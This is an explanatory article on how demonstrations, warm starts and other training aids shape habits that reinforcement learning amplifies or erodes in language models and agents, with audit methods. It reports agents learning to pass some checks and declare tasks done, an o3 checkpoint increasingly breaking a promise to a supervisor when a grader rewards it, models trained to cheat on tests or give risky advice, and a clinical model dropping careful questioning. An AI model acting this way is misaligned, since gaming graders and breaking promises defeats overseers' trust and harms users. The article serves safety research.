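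The first model's inconsistency mostly developed during reinforcement learning, so it wasn't simply a habit the model already had. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that the model could choose good moves but not explain them, and that its written reasoning rationalised a move it had effectively already chosen. Practice with sequences may have taught the other model to work out consequences in writing. The researchers tested only one base model, and the two warm starts differed in several ways, so they can't tell which difference mattered.

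Their results also show that a behaviour can affect the reward without being part of its definition. Although nobody rewarded accuracy in the models' reasoning, reinforcement learning reduced the number of false claims about the board there, presumably because such claims lead to worse moves. To know whether the reward ignores a habit, a designer therefore has to check whether the habit affects success.

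*EASE-KV* (2026) reports a simpler case, in which a policy learns to allocate memory by choosing adjustments such as 0, +2 or −4. After one warm start, the policy chose 0 in 85% of cases and reached 75.5% accuracy. Trained from scratch, it chose −4 in 81% of cases and reached 73.5%. Accuracy alone would hardly show that the two policies behave differently.

The difference between two warm starts sometimes affects performance only after reinforcement learning. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) compares agents that work through a computer's command line. A narrow warm start and a more diverse one produced similar scores at first, but the diverse one led to much better scores after reinforcement learning. In another test, agents received partial reward for passing some of a task's checks. Training from the narrow start improved results on familiar tasks but worsened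 them on others, which fits an agent learning to pass some checks and then declare the job finished. Training from a diverse start, with everything else unchanged, improved results on the other tasks.

### Copying an expert

Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, found a similar problem with expert demonstrations. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to handle airline and retail customer service, where it has to talk to a simulated customer, use software tools and follow company rules. They compared three starting points:

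- the original model;
- a copy trained to imitate a 31-billion-parameter expert;
- a copy trained on its own attempts, with the expert's explanation and correction of each mistake.

All three models were then trained with GRPO for 300 updates, using the same settings. The imitating model earned more reward in training than the original model, but it succeeded no more often on held-out tasks. The model that had learned from explanations did about 5 percentage points better on those tasks than either of the others. It matched the original model's best result after about 60 updates.

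Imitation had looked useful before reinforcement learning, when the imitating model succeeded on 53.3% of the held-out tasks, compared with 47.8% for the original. Zeng and colleagues suspect that copying the expert's solutions taught the model patterns specific to the training tasks, and that reinforcement learning amplified those patterns because it used the same tasks. That would fit the toy model, but they didn't test the explanation, which they could have done by using different tasks for each stage. The comparison also covers only one model.

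Imitation can teach a model bad habits before reinforcement learning starts. On a simulated shopping site, three models trained to imitate the same expert succeeded 15% to 19% of the time, compared with 24% to 43% before the training. They kept searching for products until they ran out of turns, apparently because they had learned to explore like the expert without learning when to stop.

### Seeded reasoning habits and formats

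A warm start can also supply a habit that makes later learning possible. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) gave two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. Qwen improved much more. It already had habits such as checking its work and backtracking, which Llama mostly lacked. After a warm start on examples of these habits, Llama matched Qwen. Examples that showed these habits but reached wrong answers worked about as well as examples with correct answers.

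The reward favoured these habits only indirectly, but they clearly helped the models succeed. The result is therefore stronger evidence that a model needs to start with a useful behaviour than that training preserves a useless one. It also may not hold for every task. Dionisopoulos and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in chess and found no clear trend, except that weaker models tended to use fewer reasoning strategies as training went on.

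The starting mixture can also come from pretraining. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao et al., 2025) pretrained models from scratch on known mixtures of maths datasets with solutions in different formats. After reinforcement learning, the models' answers were mostly in one format. Models of different sizes trained on the same mixture could settle on different formats, so a format's share of the data doesn't by itself determine which format dominates. A format may also dominate because the model solves more problems with it, in which case the reward does favour it.

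The same narrowing can affect which problems a model learns to solve. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose few early successes came from a small number of maths problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning collapsed towards those successes. Enriched sampling, which exposed the model to a wider variety of successes, delayed or prevented the collapse. A training aid can therefore reduce this narrowing as well as cause it.

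### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless habit through several generations of language models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The habit was strongest in an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Those figures imply about 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

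The model's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins began with a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, the signal gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other answers to the same problem. The signal applied only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, but mentions increased by nearly the same proportion without those instructions.

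Developers often train models on text that earlier models wrote, which probably helped the habit spread further. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's supervised training data. Such data can make a habit more common at the start of the next round of reinforcement learning, which may then increase it again. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned these creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

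OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company also added an instruction against mentioning goblins to its coding assistant. The episode shows that a habit can continue through the training data after the reward for it is gone. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning amplifies habits the reward ignores, because this habit originally earned extra reward.

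### When training removes a habit

Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, found that reinforcement learning can erode a careful habit. In one of their simulations, a 4-billion-parameter medical model decides whether to renew a prescription, and can first ask questions, for example about kidney function or side effects. The reward depends on the patient's hidden risk and the model's decision, with 0.03 subtracted for each question.

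They warm-started the model on 800 example dialogues and then used GRPO. The table gives average rewards on new cases.

| Model | Questions per case | All cases | High-risk cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warm start | 2.2 | 0.386 | 0.151 |
| After the warm start | 2.8 | 0.318 | 0.195 |
| After reinforcement learning | 1.3 | 0.431 | 0.032 |

Reinforcement learning improved the average but made the model worse on high-risk cases than it was before any of this training. Asking 1.5 fewer questions accounts for only 0.045 of the overall gain of 0.113, so the model must also have made better decisions on the more common cases. The high-risk result comes from one training run and only seven cases.

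This habit affected the reward because every question carried a penalty, so the result doesn't contradict the toy model's prediction for equally rewarded approaches. It is closer to the case of the honest approach and the exploit, where the behaviour from a good warm start lasts for a while before training replaces it with something that earns more reward. An extra reward for informative questions only delayed the habit's decline. At an early checkpoint, the high-risk score was 0.205 with the extra reward and −0.007 without it, but by the end of training the score with the extra reward had fallen to 0.043.

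The same researchers also tested whether reinforcement learning could make up for examples missing from the warm-start data. In a simulation of emergency diagnosis, they removed every high-risk example, and the model never chose emergency treatment, so reinforcement learning had no such choices to reinforce. When they kept 30% of the high-risk examples, the model chose emergency treatment in 21% of its attempts. Further training then made its typical high-risk decision less harmful, but also made it much less likely to follow a near-ideal procedure at least once in 12 attempts.

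### When training uncovers a rare move

A low starting probability doesn't always keep a good action rare. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained chess models of up to a billion parameters on human games. They warm-started the models on written-out sequences of possible moves, then gave them puzzles. Each position had one correct move, and a model received a reward of 1 only if it got every move in the solution right. They estimated the probability of each legal move from 128 samples of the model's reasoning per puzzle.

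On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often raised correct moves from a probability below 5% into the top three. This contradicts the idea that reinforcement learning only strengthens what a model already prefers. It is compatible with the toy model, in which the only rewarded action eventually dominates however rare it is at first, as long as its probability isn't zero. When a puzzle has only one correct move, a more common move can't earn the same reward.

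The toy model explains another of their findings less well. On hard puzzles, training also more often strengthened *wrong* moves that the model already preferred. If each puzzle had its own logits, a common wrong move would lose probability fastest, because the model would try it most often and get no reward. A likely explanation is that the puzzles share one network. A hard puzzle that the model never solves gives no gradient of its own, so its moves change mainly through training on other puzzles, where a similar-looking move may have been right.

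## Testing for imported behaviour and reducing it

Reinforcement learning can amplify a habit, leave it alone or wear it away, and theory can't reliably predict which will happen in a given run. A designer therefore has to measure habits directly. An audit can take four steps:

1. List features of the demonstrations or curriculum that the reward does not depend on.
2. Measure each feature before training, after the warm start and at several points during reinforcement learning.
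3. Train more agents that differ only in the training aid, and compare them at equal return.
4. Test the agents from the real start, away from the demonstrated routes, and where the intended goal and a proxy call for different actions.

### Choosing what to measure

For a robot, the list might include the side on which it passes obstacles and how hard it grips. For a language model, it might include tone, layout and how often the model asks a question before acting. To check that the reward doesn't depend on a feature, the designer can compare the success rates of rollouts with and without that feature. The rollouts should come from the same policy and the same task, because otherwise a habit that appears mostly on easy tasks will look useful.

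The list can include only features that somebody thought of. To find others, the designer can train a classifier to tell two groups of agents apart by their rollouts, then check which features it relies on. The test rollouts should come from training runs left out of the classifier's training data, since it could otherwise succeed by recognising quirks of individual runs.

Each feature needs an exact definition before training starts. *CriticHack* (2026) gives a good example, in which a robot has to open one of two drawers. A wrong-object failure occurs when the task fails and the other drawer opens more than 20 mm further. The paper tests all ten trained policies and their shared starting policy on the same 512 held-out cases.

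Early measurements matter because a habit can form quickly. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tracked how often models gave misaligned answers during *midtraining*, a stage between pretraining and the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. The rate typically reached its final level fairly early in that stage.

Researchers can also look for changes inside the network. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) does this for seven traits, such as harmlessness. For each trait, it averages the network's internal activity under 150 combinations of prompt and question that encourage the trait, then subtracts the average under 150 that discourage it. The difference gives a direction to monitor during training. A shift along this direction is only indirect evidence of a change in behaviour, so the designer still has to test the behaviour.

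A poorly chosen measure can hide a decline in performance. In Murphy and Saenz's prescription task, reinforcement learning made the model worse on high-risk cases, but the score stayed at its maximum on a measure of whether good high-risk decisions still appeared among the model's sampled attempts. Murphy and Saenz recommend checking subgroups whenever reinforcement learning seems to improve on a warm start.

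### Comparing agents that differ only in the aid

The comparison agents might learn from another demonstrator, a different schedule or, where feasible, no aid. A second demonstrator will probably differ in skill as well as style, so an edited copy of the same demonstrations is often a cleaner comparison. Everything else should stay the same, including the starting weights, practice tasks and test cases.

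Comparing agents at equal return matters because habits change as an agent improves. In the toy model of two equally good routes, the split between the routes became more lopsided as the success rate rose. Two agents with different success rates could therefore have different habits just because one has learned more. The designer can compare checkpoints with similar success rates, but those checkpoints may have had different amounts of training, so the designer should also report how the habit changed over the whole run.

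Agents with similar scores can behave differently, as the opposite memory choices in *EASE-KV* showed. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies traits that pass from a judge model to a student through the judge's scores. The students' final rewards, answer lengths and entropy were almost the same across nine conditions, so none of these measures would have revealed how much of the trait each student had picked up.

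### A worked example

Suppose a designer warm-starts a programming model on demonstrations, 30% of which put double quotes around text where single quotes would work equally well. In the comparison condition, the designer edits the same demonstrations to use only single quotes. The model will still sometimes use double quotes, because it saw them in pretraining. The designer does five training runs per condition and samples 200 rollouts from each trained model. The table shows invented results for the share of rollouts with double quotes.

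| Demonstrations | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% with double quotes | 22% | 35% | 41% | 58% | 69% | 45% |
| Edited to single quotes | 12% | 20% | 27% | 38% | 53% | 30% |

The comparison has only ten independent results, five from runs with the original demonstrations and five from runs with the edited ones. Rollouts from the same run aren't independent because they share a network and a training history, including any lucky early successes. A t-test on the ten shares, one per run, gives a probability of about 0.2 of a gap at least as large as the 15 percentage points observed if the edit had no effect. Treating the data as 1,000 independent rollouts per condition would put that probability below one in a hundred billion.

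The variance of a condition's average shows what more data would achieve:

[σ² + p(1 − p)/n] / R.

Here R is the number of runs, n is the number of rollouts per run, p is the typical share of rollouts with the trait, and σ is the standard deviation of the true shares between runs. With 200 rollouts, sampling error adds only about 3 percentage points to a run's result, while the true shares differ between runs by about 17. Doubling the number of runs would therefore reduce the uncertainty by 29%, compared with about 1% for doubling the number of rollouts per run.

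The next table shows the smallest true difference that a t-test would detect 80% of the time, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and the same variation between runs.

| Runs per condition | Detectable difference |
|---|---|
| 5 | 35 percentage points |
| 10 | 23 percentage points |
| 20 | 16 percentage points |
| 40 | 11 percentage points |

The designer would need more than 20 runs per condition to reliably detect the 15-point difference. Treating the rollouts as independent would wrongly suggest that five runs could detect a difference of 6 points. If 20 runs is too many, the designer could use a larger contrast, for example by putting double quotes in every demonstration instead of 30% of them. That would test whether the habit can carry over, but not how much carries over from the original mixture.

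Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to do such calculations and warn that the error rates can be wrong when the test's assumptions fail. This matters here because training that amplifies small leads may push some runs towards 0% and others towards 100%. A *permutation test* doesn't assume a particular distribution. It calculates how often randomly dividing the same results into two groups would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. With three runs per condition, there are only 20 possible divisions, so even a perfect separation would occur by chance 10% of the time. With five runs per condition, there are 252 divisions, and the probability is 0.8%.

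Runs with identical settings can differ widely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) split ten runs of a simulated running task into two groups of five. Only the random seeds differed, yet a t-test gave a "significant" difference between the groups (p = 0.0016). Averaging runs can also hide different outcomes. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) found that bad behaviour appeared at very different times in different runs, and they advise looking at each run separately.

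### Testing away from the aid

If an agent's training episodes began near the goal or along a demonstration, designers should test it from the task's real start. They should also start it beside the demonstrated route, block that route, and include levels where the intended goal and its likely proxies call for different behaviour. These tests can show whether an agent prefers one behaviour or is incapable of another. For example, if an agent takes the upper corridor whenever both are open, closing that corridor can show whether it uses the lower one competently or gets stuck.

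The equivalent for a language model is to test it on variations of the training context. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) starts from a message in which "John" introduces himself as a grader who gives low scores to cautious answers. One version rewords the message, another changes the name to Maria, and a third adds that John is off duty and isn't scoring the conversation. If the model misbehaves for John but not for Maria, it probably learned to respond to the name. If it stops misbehaving when John is off duty, its behaviour probably depends on whether it expects a score.

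### Methods from animal studies

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) used biologists' methods for studying animal behaviour to analyse agents that search for food and water while avoiding predators. They mapped the agents' paths, counted return visits, and tested whether the networks' internal activity could predict where the agents would go. In new surroundings, the agents first explored in widening loops and later returned directly to places where they had found food.

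A statistical model of the agents' choices between food patches showed that they preferred patches where they had eaten less often, and that being near water made no difference. In another test, agents that could see only ahead had similar final scores to those that could see all round, but behaved very differently.

A choice model can also measure the strength of an imported habit. Suppose the designer varies the length of the upper route in the gridworld and finds that

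ln(P_upper / P_lower) = 1.5 − 0.5x,

where x is the number of extra steps on the upper route. When the routes are equally long, the agent goes over the wall 82% of the time. It chooses evenly only when the upper route is 1.5/0.5 = 3 steps longer, so its preference is worth three wasted steps. If agents trained on the opposite demonstration have an intercept of about −1.5 instead of 1.5, the preference came from the demonstration. The designer should fit the model to each run separately and compare the fitted values across runs.

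### Testing why an agent behaves well

A model may act well because it wants to do what its users intend or because it expects a grader to reward it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, developed a way to tell these motives apart, which involves changing what a model believes about its grader:

1. Write thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader rewards one behaviour and users or developers prefer the opposite.
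2. Write a matching set with the preferences reversed.
3. Train one copy of the model on each set.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare their behaviour.

The documents describe only what each party wants, so a model can't copy an example of the behaviour. Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but a model may recognise that as a test.

If R is how often a model shows behaviour f, the *grader gap* is

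R(grader wants f, developer opposes it) − R(developer wants f, grader opposes it).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The opposing party is necessary because a model that learns only about the grader may assume that users want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues compare log-odds instead of rates for their main results, since a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to change.

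They tested four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew on average as reinforcement learning went on, while gaps between other parties changed comparatively little. One task required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish the task. The table shows how often the model broke that promise.

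| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, developer wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, developer wants finishing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The method also gave sensible results for models with known tendencies. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on programming tests had an average gap of 86 points on a choice of coding style, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The method worked less well on a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four test sets. Højmark and colleagues suspect that its training was too weak to overcome the original model's leanings.

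The o3 evidence comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the increase was weaker or uncertain on some of those tasks. The documents can also have side effects. At the early checkpoint, both sets made the model break its promise less often than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. A gap near zero is particularly hard to interpret, because the model may not seek reward or may have failed to absorb or recall the documents. The failed attempt to replicate the effect with Olmo 3 is hard to interpret for the same reason.

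The experiment shows that a motive changed during training, but not whether a training aid contributed. To find out, a designer could run the test on models that differ only in their warm start. This would take a lot of compute, as Højmark and colleagues trained 36 altered copies of each o3 checkpoint.

### Changing the demonstrations

The most direct remedy is to remove an unwanted habit from the demonstrations before training. This lowers the habit's starting share, which matters most when success is rare. But deleting recordings can remove rare and useful examples, so editing the recordings is often better. For a robot, the designer could add a mirrored copy of each recording, with left and right exchanged. This removes any systematic preference for one side, but a run that starts at 50/50 can still drift to one side by chance.

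Keeping only correct demonstrations is not enough, because a model can still learn an unwanted way of working from them. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) found that the correctness of the worked solutions in the warm start had little effect on reinforcement learning, and attributes this to their structure mattering more than their content.

Filtering can also miss traits that aren't visible in any single example. Riché, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, point to experiments in which models picked up a trait from data that researchers had filtered to remove it. Traits can also transfer through a judge's scores, which cleaning the demonstrations doesn't prevent.

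Using several demonstrators helps if their habits differ. If one goes left and another goes right, the agent at least sees both routes. It helps less when the demonstrators share a habit, as several copies of one language model probably would. Reinforcement learning may also favour the most successful demonstrator and reinforce its other habits, much as rewarding Alice's correct answers made her refusals more common in the experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues. Having every demonstrator cover every kind of task makes these linked behaviours easier to spot, and editing the recordings can separate them.

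### Changing the rest of training

Fading the aid removes its continuing influence, and the robot experiments with fading penalties suggest this can work well. But fading does little to remove an established habit that doesn't reduce reward. If the aid fades before the agent can succeed without it, learning may stall, so the designer should track how often the agent succeeds without the aid during fading.

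A final training phase on the real task distribution, from the real start, rewards the agent for dropping habits that reduce its return there. It also corrects odds that the curriculum distorted. However, the designer needs to know that distribution, and the correction may not carry over beyond it. In Barzdukas and colleagues' experiment with dated questions, the model still refused questions from 2027 after the second round of training, which used questions from 2026. In another test, they divided questions into six groups, and training on three taught the model to refuse the other three. They designed these models to fail in this way, so the results show that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

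If a feature matters, the designer can add it to the reward. A penalty for crossing the flower bed gives the robot an incentive to take the other route, which it would not have in a final phase without the penalty. But the designer has to measure the feature accurately and choose a large enough penalty, because a small difference in reward may take a very long time to overcome an established habit. In Murphy and Saenz's experiment, the extra reward for informative questions only delayed the loss of careful questioning. OpenAI's goblins show that the effects of rewarding one style can also spread further than intended.

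Another option is to seed the demonstrations with desired behaviour. Before reinforcement learning begins, *Behavior Injection* adds examples of exploring and of using what the model knows well. Its tests measure reasoning ability, so they don't show that a seeded safety habit would last. The habit is more likely to last if it also helps the agent succeed.

A designer can also train several agents and keep the one that behaves best. This makes use of variation between runs, but the chosen agent may have scored well by luck, so it needs testing on new cases. Geodesic raises the question of whether developers could instead discard bad early updates and steer a run onto a better path. They would then not have to finish bad runs, if early behaviour predicts the final habits well enough.

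### Preparing a language model before reinforcement learning

Some developers try to control what a model learns from flawed training. In *inoculation prompting*, they explicitly tell the model to misbehave during training and remove that instruction afterwards. They hope the model will associate the bad behaviour with the instruction instead of adopting it generally.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether an earlier stage of training could have the same effect. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents in which AI systems misbehave only in a "quarantine" mode, marked by a new token. They then trained the model to give risky advice in that mode. Outside that mode, the model gave risky advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% without those documents. On broader tests of misbehaviour, the rates were 17% and 41%.

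The separation was incomplete. Telling the model in plain words that it was in quarantine mode raised the rates to 51% and 37%, even without the special token. Ordinary inoculation prompting was better than the new method at preventing risky advice and did about as well on the broader tests. The new method also had little consistent effect on a 30-billion-parameter model and mixed effects on one with 550 billion.

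With reinforcement learning, which method worked better depended on the task. When the model was rewarded only for harmful advice, the most varied set of documents kept misbehaviour low in every run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one. When the model also had to follow formatting instructions, inoculation prompting did better. Adding similar formatting instructions to the test questions brought back some of the misbehaviour in the quarantine-trained models.

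Some evidence also supports starting earlier, in pretraining. According to Tice, a Geodesic researcher, models pretrained on synthetic text about well-behaved AI became more aligned, and the benefit lasted through later training. But Geodesic Research notes that replications have found some of this benefit fading.

Other ideas are still proposals. Riché and colleagues, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, distinguish between exploring actions and exploring motives. Many motives can produce the same rewarded action, so developers might be able to influence which motive a model learns without preventing it from earning reward. If developers block rewarded actions instead, the model can earn more reward by finding a way round the restriction. Riché and colleagues acknowledge that existing experiments don't cleanly separate the effect of shaping motives from other effects.

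Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* suggests giving the model a relatively harmless form of reward-seeking to fall back on, so that if some training rewards are faulty, they strengthen that motive instead of a more dangerous one. Developers would be deliberately importing a motive they usually try to avoid.

Geodesic Research wants to build a starting point that makes a model less likely to try misaligned ways of thinking, to learn them if it does try them, and to carry them into new situations. It also wants to prevent one bad habit from making the model more broadly misaligned. It plans to test candidate starting points by training large open models at length with reinforcement learning on faulty rewards. One reader objected that such tests can include only faults their designers thought of, and that the most dangerous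 faults may be ones nobody anticipated.
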